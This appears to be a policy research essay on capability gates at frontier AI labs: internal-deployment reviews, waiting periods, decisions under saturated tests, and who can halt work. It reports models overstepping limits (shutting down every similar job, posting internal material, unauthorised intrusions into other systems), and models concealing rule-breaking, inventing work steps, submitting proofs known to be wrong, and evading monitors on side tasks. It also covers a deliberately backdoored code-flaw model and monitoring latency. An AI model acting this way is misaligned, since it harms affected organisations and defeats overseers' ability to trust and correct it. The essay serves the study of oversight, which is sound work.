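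Internal use also brings the next capability jump sooner. Suppose the jump would take eight months of research at the old pace. With a model that makes progress 1.6 times as fast, roughly the figure implied by METR's measurements at Anthropic, it would take five. A developer that tests every six months would then complete no rounds of tests before the jump, instead of one. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. If effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, a safety margin of four times the effective compute would last about four months at the faster pace instead of 7.6. Four months of internal use could therefore use up the whole margin before the model reached a release gate.

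### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested the model was ready. It added a gate for Mythos Preview because of the progress it saw during the model's training. For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of tools that let it act on its own, such as the programming agent Claude Code, and gave access only to a small testing group. Specialists in alignment, security and the study of models' internal workings ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the block.

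In one test, another AI model put Mythos Preview through simulated situations and looked for bad behaviour. Staff repeated the test while suppressing the internal signals that appear when the model recognises a test. They also replayed a week of real coding requests from employees to see what the model would have done. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Other tests examined whether it hid its abilities, how well it could evade monitoring, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning.

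The team found no sign of consistent hidden goals. The model refused to help steal the weights or keys, even under pressure, and once told a user about malicious instructions it had received. But it was better than its predecessor at completing side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes invented steps in its work or submitted proofs that it knew were wrong. The team recommended going ahead.

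The worst behaviour appeared afterwards, during internal use, when Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it shut down all similar jobs for every user, despite warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public page. In rare cases it tried to conceal that it had broken a rule. The company later wrote that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them.

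Rare behaviour of this kind is almost impossible to find in a day. Anthropic put the rate of concealment in early versions at less than one interaction in 100,000. If a behaviour occurs exactly that often, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent sessions is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*n*

Anthropic's standard automated audit runs 2,300 sessions on each model, which gives about a 2% chance of seeing the bad behaviour. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 sessions. Audits do better in practice because their situations are designed to provoke bad behaviour, but only if those situations resemble the ones in which the behaviour occurs.

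In this case the tests did not resemble real use closely enough. Anthropic had worried most about long sessions in which the model works on its own, and these are hard for an automated tester to simulate convincingly. Keeping the testing group small had protected the company's systems, but it meant the model saw less variety than in real use. The deadline encouraged staff to look for the most obvious failures. The company also thought it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier snapshot to find technical problems.

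One day is very short by the standards of the field. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. But a month of the same tests might have missed the same behaviour, because the tests did not imitate real work well enough.

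Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) conclude in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that testing before deployment remains necessary but should not be the main control. They would rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. An experiment described in Anthropic's risk update supports this view. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to add flaws to code, but only after the model had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit missed this behaviour, but its monitoring of model use detected it.

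An internal gate should therefore open in steps. A small group could first use the model on unimportant tasks with limited access, then a larger group could use it on ordinary code, and each step would need a new approval. A pilot that produced 10,000 sessions a day would take a month to reach the 300,000 sessions in the calculation above. Review teams will rarely get a month, so staff should expect to find some faults after the gate opens, and should be able to withdraw access quickly.

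### Models that never reach a release gate

Anthropic said it would repeat the review for later models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the software its staff use. It has since had models for which an internal gate was the only one available. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company's August 2026 risk report covers two internal models. One was broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely. The other was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use. A developer that tested models only before release would never have tested this second model, however much research the model did.

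The August report also disclosed a case in which agents without the usual restrictions had access to sensitive resources while nobody monitored them. A short review is easier to defend if monitoring will catch what the review misses, so before approving a model, reviewers should confirm that monitoring covers every tool and every group that will use it.

The gate has also caused delays. In November, Anthropic said it had pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

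### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI tightened its internal rules after incidents in July 2026 in which unreleased models took unauthorised actions, some affecting another company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of one model had revealed kinds of failure that tests had missed, and that the company had paused access to the model.

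In November, OpenAI set out a process with three stages and a safety review before a model can advance. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the document, describes what changes when employees start to use a model:

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers who train, test and use it | Isolated environments, with no live internet during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
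| Internal deployment | Employees doing practical work | More of the internet, staff messages, code and internal infrastructure | The model's alignment, controls on the system around it, live monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside | Whatever the product and the customer allow | Alignment and system controls |

Reviewers judge whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This is more useful than a single verdict on the model, because a model that is safe enough to answer questions may not be safe enough to edit the company's code. Giving an approved model a new tool should therefore require another review. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

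The company also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, in case a review was wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August that the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. By November OpenAI also had a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家. Most of the delay would therefore come before the instruction, while the system investigates and a person decides. A model that can run commands every few seconds could do a lot in half an hour, so access to the most sensitive systems needs controls that block an action before it happens.

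OpenAI's research stage includes using models as well as training and testing them, so the company needs to be careful about where research ends and internal deployment begins. A model in an isolated environment cannot reach the company's main systems, but it could still design experiments or improve training code. If staff then apply the results, the model has sped up its successor's development before the internal deployment review. Isolation limits the damage a model can do directly, but to control the pace of research, the company also needs a rule about what may leave the isolated environment.

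### Gates that block and duties to report

The 24-hour review and OpenAI's stage reviews block work until someone approves it. Anthropic's written policy mostly imposes weaker obligations, such as the 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model. Staff can use the model during those 30 days, and the policy does not require them to stop once the analysis is published.

A company can also miss a reporting deadline and carry on its work as before. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this happened in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's policy required it to discuss the risks when it released a significantly more capable model. The company published that discussion on 7 April, but the piece cites evidence that its launch partners had received the model well before then. If giving partners access counts as a release, the discussion was late.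 Employees and partners were using the model in the meantime.

Reports are useful because writing them forces staff to set out their reasoning, and outsiders can use them to press for changes before the next model. State laws on internal use rely mainly on reports of this kind. But a report can only protect against the model it describes if the company publishes it before the model starts work. A simple improvement would be to bar the model from AI research until the company has published the analysis. The company would then have a reason to finish quickly, because a missed deadline would delay its own work.

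### Waiting periods

A waiting period delays use of a new model for a fixed time, whatever its test results. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. The Straits Times reported that he recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry and might lengthen Anthropic's own period over time.

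A stricter proposal from the same month would require a developer to file a fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before using the model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and could later rise to 90. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and changing even one weight produces a different code. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the code. The auditor can therefore confirm later which model the developer filed, and when, without holding a copy that someone could steal.

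Anthropic's version of this rule blocks only research meant to make future models more capable, and exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that the company draws the line between exempt and forbidden work. That line is often unclear because some work, such as writing software that runs experiments faster, helps safety and capability researchers equally. A ban on everything except safety tests is easier to check, because an auditor only has to find out whether anyone outside the testing group has used the model.

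But the broader ban on all real work could delay the discovery of serious faults until the wait was over. Anthropic discovered the most serious faults in Mythos Preview when staff used it for real work. A better rule might allow closely monitored use on unimportant tasks during the wait and keep the model out of AI research. AI Futures Notes similarly favors using a new model first in settings with lower stakes than a company's own AI research.

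The start of the waiting period is hard to define. Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, but developers often keep training a model in small rounds after it is ready to use. If the wait starts when the developer files a fingerprint, the developer will want to file early. It could file one for an unfinished checkpoint, keep training for ten days, and then claim that the wait was over. But if every change to the weights restarted the wait, a minor safety fix would add another ten days' delay, and staff might put it off. A workable rule would restart the wait only if further training used more than a small, stated amount of computation or noticeably raised the model's test scores.

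The rule must also state which models it covers. Anthropic's rule applies to each model that "advances the frontier". A company could avoid such a rule by making many small updates, none of which looks like an advance. To prevent this, each update should be compared with the last model that completed a wait. A model trained specially for AI research might also escape the rule if the comparison uses only general tests. The rule should cover a model's output as well as its direct use. Otherwise, staff could use a model still in its waiting period to generate training data or solve research problems, then give the results to an older model that they are already allowed to use.

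Some emergencies would justify an exception. If attackers were inside the company's network, for example, the newest model might be the best at finding the flaw they used. Anthropic's exemption for security work would already allow this. A stricter rule would need an exception limited to one task and a few days, with a record that the auditor can read afterwards. Falling behind a competitor should not count as an emergency, because a company could claim that at almost any time.

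Even a well-drafted waiting period does little unless the company uses the time. Ten or 14 days is enough for automated tests and a small pilot. The European code's 20 business days come to about four weeks. A 60-day wait would leave time for evaluations and repairs.

### A longer lag for AI research

A lag rule sets a minimum age for the models a company uses in AI research. Under a nine-month lag, for example, researchers could not use a model trained in January until October. Other employees could use it much sooner, and the company could sell it as soon as it passed the release gate. The company could then learn from months of real use before trusting the model to develop its successors.

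AI Futures Notes suggests a related rule that depends on order instead of time. Once a model can do nearly all AI research, the company would have to release it to the public before using it for that research. Outsiders would then see what the model could do before it helped build anything stronger. The author thinks the biggest drawback of public release may be that it speeds up AI research at other companies, and notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its public models for frontier AI research. The rule would also be hard to apply to a model too dangerous to release, since the company could never use it for research.

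The cost of any wait depends on how quickly models become more useful to researchers. If the progress multiplier doubles every *D* months and researchers must use tools that are *W* months older, they work at

2^(−*W*/*D*)

of the pace that the newest model would allow. The table applies this to the periods above. Its last column shows how much effective compute grows during the wait at nine times a year.

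| Wait | Slower research, if the multiplier doubles yearly | Slower research, if it doubles every three months | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2% | 7% | 1.06 times |
| 14 days | 3% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 60 days | 11% | 37% | 1.4 times |
| 90 days | 16% | 50% | 1.7 times |
| Nine months | 41% | 88% | 5.2 times |

These figures are calculated as if improvement were smooth and the wait had no effect on the multiplier's own growth. A nine-month lag would slow that growth considerably, so 88% overstates the lasting effect. Still, the pattern is a point in favour of waiting periods. They slow the work little while AI adds slowly to the pace of research, and automatically slow it more if the feedback loop speeds up.

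A wait also limits how many times a year a model can build its successor. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 90-day wait four, and a nine-month lag one or two. Any enforced minimum wait rules out Ord's most explosive cases, but 26 generations a year could still be far too fast for a company's tests. Anthropic's current period is therefore mainly useful as a trial of the procedure.

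### Safety research and unused capability

A complete ban would considerably hinder safety researchers. They want to study the strongest model and use it as an assistant, and a nine-month-old model may not show the faults that worry them. Exempting safety work would avoid this, but two of the six dangers in Anthropic's risk update concern a model that undermines safety research. A misaligned model could do more harm in that work than in most ordinary programming. A sensible rule would let researchers study the new model immediately but require a review before they rely on it to design safeguards or judge other models.

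A delay between training a model and using it internally also lets a capability gap build up. After 14 days the gap is small, but after nine months the company's best model has about 5.2 times the effective compute of the one its researchers use. If the company or a government suddenly ended the delay rule, research could speed up sharply. The gap is also larger than the fourfold increase that once triggered a new round of tests at Anthropic. It would be safer to shorten the delay by one month at a time, so that each step multiplies effective compute by about 1.2, and to test how each step affects the pace of research before taking the next.

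### Rivals who do not wait

A company that waits alone gives its competitors an advantage. In the slower case in the table, a rival with equally good models and no waiting period would gain about ten days of progress a year on a company that waits 14 days, more than two months on one that waits 90 days, and about eight months on one with a nine-month lag. A leading company could probably accept the first of these losses, but few would accept the last unless the law required it of everyone. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to impose the 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. It also quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

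Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises a paper that treats the decision to stop as a game between rival companies. Stopping first is risky because the rival may never stop, or may be slow to learn of the decision. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, since a rational rival will follow sooner. But each company also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Better information alone may therefore leave both companies waiting, which is a reason to agree on a date for both to stop.

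*Could internal model transparency tame the ai race* proposes that a company using a model internally should also have to offer it to researchers at rival companies, so that no company could use a private model to pull ahead. But the rule would spread a dangerous ability to more organisations as soon as one had it, and it would speed up competitors that had been slower for lack of good tools. It would need to come with a waiting period, because it removes part of the incentive to race without giving anyone more time to test.

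For a common waiting period to work, each company also needs evidence that the others are keeping to it. A filed fingerprint proves that a company had a specific model on a given date, but not that staff did not use it afterwards. An auditor would have to inspect records from the computers that run the model and check that the company had no other computers that could run a copy.

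## Deciding when the tests cannot settle the question

A gate is easy to apply when a model's scores are well above or below the threshold, but after a fast gain they often aren't. The model gets almost everything right on the old tests, staff haven't finished building harder ones, and people who have used the model disagree about what it can do. The company still has to decide whether to continue work, and its decision depends on how it treats this uncertainty.

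### What a saturated test can still show

A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that it no longer separates safe models from unsafe ones. Many tests for dangerous abilities saturate early because their tasks are easier than the dangerous act. A model that passes them may therefore still lack the ability, though failing them can rule it out.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is over a threshold, and that any model over the threshold would pass a certain test. When the test was new, 5% of models below the threshold passed it, so a pass would have raised the chance from 10% to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 69%. Now 80% of models below the threshold pass, so a pass raises the chance from 10% to 12%.

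Anthropic had nearly reached this point in AI research by February 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) describes two internal sets of research tasks that Anthropic gave to Claude Opus 4.6. On one, the model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. The designer of the other had judged that a score below 0.6 would show that a model was not equal to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The company could therefore no longer use the test to argue that the model couldn't do the job, although the score didn't show that it could.

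A large jump can saturate many tests at once. After Mythos Preview did so in April, Anthropic had to rely more on trends in overall scores, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on staff reports, which it called subjective and not necessarily reliable. The problem remained in August, when Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quoted the company as saying it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

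### Three rules for deciding under doubt

A company can follow a cautious rule, which treats the threshold as crossed unless the evidence rules that out, or a permissive rule, which treats it as not crossed until the evidence shows that it is. It can instead weigh the expected harm of going ahead against what would be lost by holding back.

The cautious rule makes the company pay for safeguards on some models that don't need them, and this happens more often as tests saturate. It also gives the company a reason to build better tests, because only a good test can clear a model. The permissive rule discourages better tests, because a company that tests badly finds nothing and carries on. After a capability jump, the first clear evidence of danger may be actual harm. Weighing the possible harm against the losses from delay avoids both extremes, but it requires numbers that nobody has. A company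 using this approach is also tempted to count its own losses in full and the harm to other people only roughly.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy followed the cautious rule by requiring a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Under the February 2026 rewrite, the company must still address whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it gives more weight to the overall level of risk and whether the benefits justify it.

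The rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose a model over the threshold, released without stronger safeguards, has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Safeguards would prevent 80% of that harm and would cost $50 million in computation, staff time and lost customers. If *p* is the chance that the model is over the threshold, the expected cost is *p* × $1 billion without safeguards and $50 million + *p* × $200 million with them, so safeguards reduce the expected cost when *p* is above 6.25%. A cautious company adds safeguards unless *p* is below 1%, and a permissive one adds them only if *p* is above 95%.

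| Chance that the model is over the threshold | Expected cost without safeguards | Expected cost with safeguards | Cautious rule | Permissive rule | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5 million | $51 million | Release as it is | Release as it is | Release as it is |
| 3% | $30 million | $56 million | Add safeguards | Release as it is | Release as it is |
| 20% | $200 million | $90 million | Add safeguards | Release as it is | Add safeguards |
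| 97% | $970 million | $244 million | Add safeguards | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |

A company that weighs costs should add safeguards once *p* exceeds the cost of the safeguards divided by the harm they would prevent. Here the threshold is $50 million/$800 million, or about 6%.

The answer changes if no safeguards exist and the only remedy is a three-month halt. If the halt costs $300 million and prevents all of the harm, it is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 30%. At 20%, the cautious company stops and the one that weighs costs continues. If the possible harm is $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the threshold falls to 3%. Few people would claim to know the harm to within a factor of ten, so a company that weighs costs can get almost any answer by choosing its assumptions. It should at least write them down before it sees the test results.

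Waiting for a better test often costs more than the test would save. In the 20% case, a perfect test would let the company add safeguards only if the model needed them, which would lower the expected cost from $90 million to $50 million. A better test is therefore worth at most $40 million, far less than a three-month delay would cost. The company does better to release the model with safeguards, run the test afterwards and remove the safeguards if the model passes. This only works if the safeguards already exist, which is another reason to prepare them one level ahead.

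### When doubt led to caution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections meant for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in its earlier models but could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that Opus 4 had the ability. The company later wrote that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible to implement.

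Eleven months later, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed the same threshold, and it again applied the safeguards. In June 2026 it treated Mythos 5 as having the ability. The cautious rule had let the company keep releasing models for about a year without settling the question. As Anthropic pointed out in April, exactly where a threshold lies matters less once the necessary safeguards are in place.

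A cautious decision at a capability gate protects only as well as the safeguards it triggers. About a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic says the main danger was many users getting around the filters. That is plausible, but the company made the change just as the standard was about to apply.

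A worse failure came to light later. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover these conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. According to thezvi, about 50,000 people took part, and the filters were off because a label marked the traffic as internal. A company that relies on safeguards to make up for an unclear test therefore has to check that the safeguards are running.

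Anthropic has been less cautious about its higher threshold, for novel weapons, than about its lower one, where being unable to rule out the ability had been enough to trigger safeguards. In April it acknowledged that, read literally, the higher threshold's wording already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they significantly helped the people concerned by making them more productive. In May it narrowed the wording to models that can replace scarce experts. In June it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the revised threshold, but said this was much less clear than before and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

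OpenAI followed the cautious rule with Astra in August 2026. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, but called this assessment preliminary and had not yet classified the model. OpenAI tightened security anyway, as it said it had done for biology in 2025. The final decision on 1 September confirmed the doubt. If OpenAI had waited for that decision, the model would have been under weaker controls until then.

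Mythos Preview differs because no written threshold required Anthropic to hold it back. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic gave up general sales of the model, its best, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. According to a footnote in the system card, this decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. Outsiders therefore could not have predicted the decision from the policy or known what would end the restriction. In June the company made Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, generally available.

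OpenAI likewise had no capability threshold to apply when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after alignment tests, but it could see that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Such a comparison is useful when nobody can say how much deception is dangerous, because a company can still reject a model that is more deceptive than the last one. It offers no protection if the predecessor was already too risky.

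### The dispute over automated AI research

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Its policy at the start of the month set the threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February the company determined that the model had not crossed it, but admitted that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Anthropic also published the kind of sabotage risk report that the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible response to doubt, because the company took much of the required action without having to prove whether the threshold had been crossed.

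Anthropic then rewrote the policy and published its first risk report under the new version, which rated the risk from automated research as very low. Because its best tests were nearly saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether engineers could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months by improving its tools and supporting software. According to the report, nobody thought this was more likely than not. Staff said the model couldn't manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and lacked the company knowledge needed to set priorities. The median respondent felt twice as productive with it.

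The reasoning behind the survey was sound, because a model that can't replace the most junior researcher can't replace the whole research staff. Anthropic was therefore testing for an easier ability that must come first. It chose people from infrastructure, maintenance and research roles to avoid hearing only from enthusiasts.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The biggest problem was the choice of answers. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. The published result would have been identical if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, which is too high to call very low.

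The reported agreement was also weaker than it looked. Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either misread the threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that following up only with people who gave worrying answers may make them feel pushed towards reassuring ones. One of the five never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR called this a miscount in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it.

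The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read in the opening line that the survey was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubted, too, that staff could judge the upper limit of a model they had used only briefly. The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen people all say no, up to 17% of their colleagues could say yes (at 95% confidence), because 16 people drawn from such a group would all say no about 5% of the time (0.83^16).

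METR also objected to the argument itself. It said Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research while people still chose its direction, and had treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development, without justifying that assumption. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted evidence.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use exists only after a model is released, so a company can't wait for it when deciding whether to start using a model internally, and will never have it for a model it keeps internal.

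The review also came late. METR began it on 6 March and sent Anthropic the finished version on 27 April. By then, staff had been using Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover, for two months.

Anthropic improved its evidence over the following months. For Mythos Preview, it relied more on its capability index and staff interviews. It concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. For the August risk report, it used a new test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to thezvi, the company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%.

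With a stated threshold of 85%, outsiders can see how far below it a model scores, which the survey did not allow. But Anthropic chose the threshold using its own judgment, and the test covers only one part of research, finding the cause of a known problem. Small differences in score may also mean little, since Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview on this test but better on the capability index.

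Anthropic also reworded the threshold during these months. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. On 2 April Anthropic specified the rate of progress. The median respondent to the February survey had already reported a doubling of productivity. Anthropic's chosen reading describes the danger better, because doubling productivity rarely doubles progress. But staff had already been using Mythos Preview for five weeks, so the company had some idea of which reading would put the model over the threshold. In July Anthropic excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Like the April change, this one had a reasonable argument behind it and made the threshold harder to reach.

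Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules. He thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so when a decision is pending, and should sometimes accept the consequences of a rule they have come to think mistaken. Anthropic's best reply is that the threshold was a warning sign rather than the danger itself. In August it described a doubled pace as a potential early warning of a far larger jump, in which effective compute would rise between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year.

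If the threshold is an early warning, however, a company should be readier to treat it as crossed. A false alarm would burden Anthropic less than a halt would, because its policy does not automatically stop work at this threshold. Anthropic would mainly have to take the protective steps it has planned, and get an outside review if it redacted important parts of its risk report. Its promise to delay work in two competitive situations would be more burdensome. One solution, suggested in the policy, is to add earlier thresholds that trigger milder measures.

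The argument resumed in November, when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold. Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier that progress inside the company was about 1.9 times as fast as before. He accepted Anthropic's decisions about biology and, tentatively, misalignment for the same model. He thought such judgments usually turn out well, although he considered them based largely on impressions.

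METR's figures do not settle whether the model crossed the threshold, because their ranges extend well above and below 2. If errors are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure was at least 2 is between a third and a half. METR's caveats about other causes and about tasks that are hard to check support Anthropic, but the threshold also covers a doubling that the company expects and has not yet observed. A company could fairly decide that the model had not crossed the threshold under the permissive rule, but not under the cautious one. Given these odds, and because crossing the threshold would not automatically trigger a halt, the cautious decision seems better.

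### What a record of the decision should hold

When a decision rests on judgment, outsiders can check it only if the company records how it was made. The record needs the result that would have triggered the gate, the evidence, the dissent and the date of the next test. Anthropic published more about its February decision than most companies would have, and the gaps show what a full record requires:

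| Part of the record | What Anthropic published in February 2026 | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Result that would have triggered the gate | A score of 0.6 on one set of tasks, below which the ability was ruled out | What would have counted as crossing, such as a number of "yes" answers in the survey |
| Evidence | Test scores and a summary of the survey | The exact questions and answer options, and how long each person had used the model |
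| Dissent | A note in the system card that five people had first answered differently | The first answers, the reasons for them, and the missing reply |
| Next test | A promise of another risk report in three to six months | A date, and the events that would bring it forward |

The triggering result is the most important part, and the company has to write it down before testing. Anthropic's biology tests on Mythos 5.2 show why. Graders estimated that the work teams did with the model would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, which may well be right, but a reader can't tell whether 30 days or a feasibility score of 5 would have changed the decision.

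The record should also state the rule that the company followed and its numerical estimate of the chance that the model is over the threshold. Without a number, the same evidence could be described as "we could not rule it out" or "we think it unlikely." METR recommended letting survey respondents give any percentage, or at least adding an option below 1%. It also recommended larger samples, neutral wording, and measures that might change earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

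Dissent is most informative when people record it before discussing the question. A company can publish people's first answers next to their revised ones, without names. Anthropic already collects internal criticism of its risk reports and passes it to the board. It also shows the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, but the public doesn't see their objections. The August report did include a critical review written by Claude, which is useful but not independent, since Claude is Anthropic's own model.

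Outside reviewers can see evidence that Anthropic can't publish. Under the company's policy, they comment on its reasoning, the points of disagreement and the redactions, and the company asks them to publish within 30 days. But the policy requires this review only if both Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. If Anthropic decides in a disputed case that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, the policy doesn't require anyone outside to check that decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can still request a review, but thezvi notes that it didn't for the August report. It would be better to require a review whenever Anthropic can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Reviewers should also be free to publish without the company's consent. Anthropic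 could have vetoed METR's review of the February report, although it didn't.

The date of the next test should depend on how close the decision was. If progress has sped up, a close decision could be out of date well before the next regular report. The record should therefore set an earlier test date and list the events that would bring it further forward, such as a new training phase, a new tool or a larger budget for running the model. If the better test still isn't ready on that date, permission to continue should expire.

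## Giving someone the power to stop the work

A gate can detect a capability jump and still fail, because somebody then has to stop the work and may have strong reasons not to. The company that stops loses money on idle chips and delayed products, while most of the people it protects are outside the company. If its rivals carry on, one of them may reach the same capability a few months later, and stopping will have improved safety very little.

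No single company could have removed the danger in 2026. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### The cost of stopping alone

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma can be too pessimistic. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligent AI. One of them estimates a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds the AI first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

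Suppose that country values a surviving world that it leads at 1, one that its rival leads at 0.5 and a shared one at 0.75. Extinction counts as 0, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The expected values for that country are then:

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| It races | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| It holds back | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The country's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. If both sides see the situation this way, holding back is stable once each trusts the other to do the same. But if the country sees no value in a world its rival leads, and values a shared world at 0.5, holding back together is worth only 0.45, so the country will race whatever its rival does. Carlsmith adds that a side that doesn't believe in the danger will do the same.

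The same reasoning applies to companies, and a capability jump can change the odds for the company that makes it. A company far enough ahead can use part of its lead for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". But a company can jump above its own trend without being ahead of its rivals, as the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview showed.

### Who could hold the power

A company's leaders know the most and can act fastest. OpenAI's leaders shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for anyone outside the company. But leaders are also responsible for revenue. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of its co-founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November 2026, who bought $81 billion of stock.

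Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day it announced a training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence that investors will tolerate a halt, because the announcement also contained commercial news. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the announcement described how Claude had sped up Anthropic's work on replacing outside software, and that shares in several software companies fell.

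A second possibility is to give this power to an internal body that doesn't run the business. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board even now that the company is public, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). The trust and the board must also approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead is based partly on comparing the risk with that from other companies' models.

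But replacing directors is a slow and drastic way to stop a training run, and it can fail. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. That dispute did not concern a capability gate, but it showed how hard it can be to use this kind of power against a company's leaders and employees. An internal body would do better with a narrower power, such as the right to refuse to renew permission for one training run.

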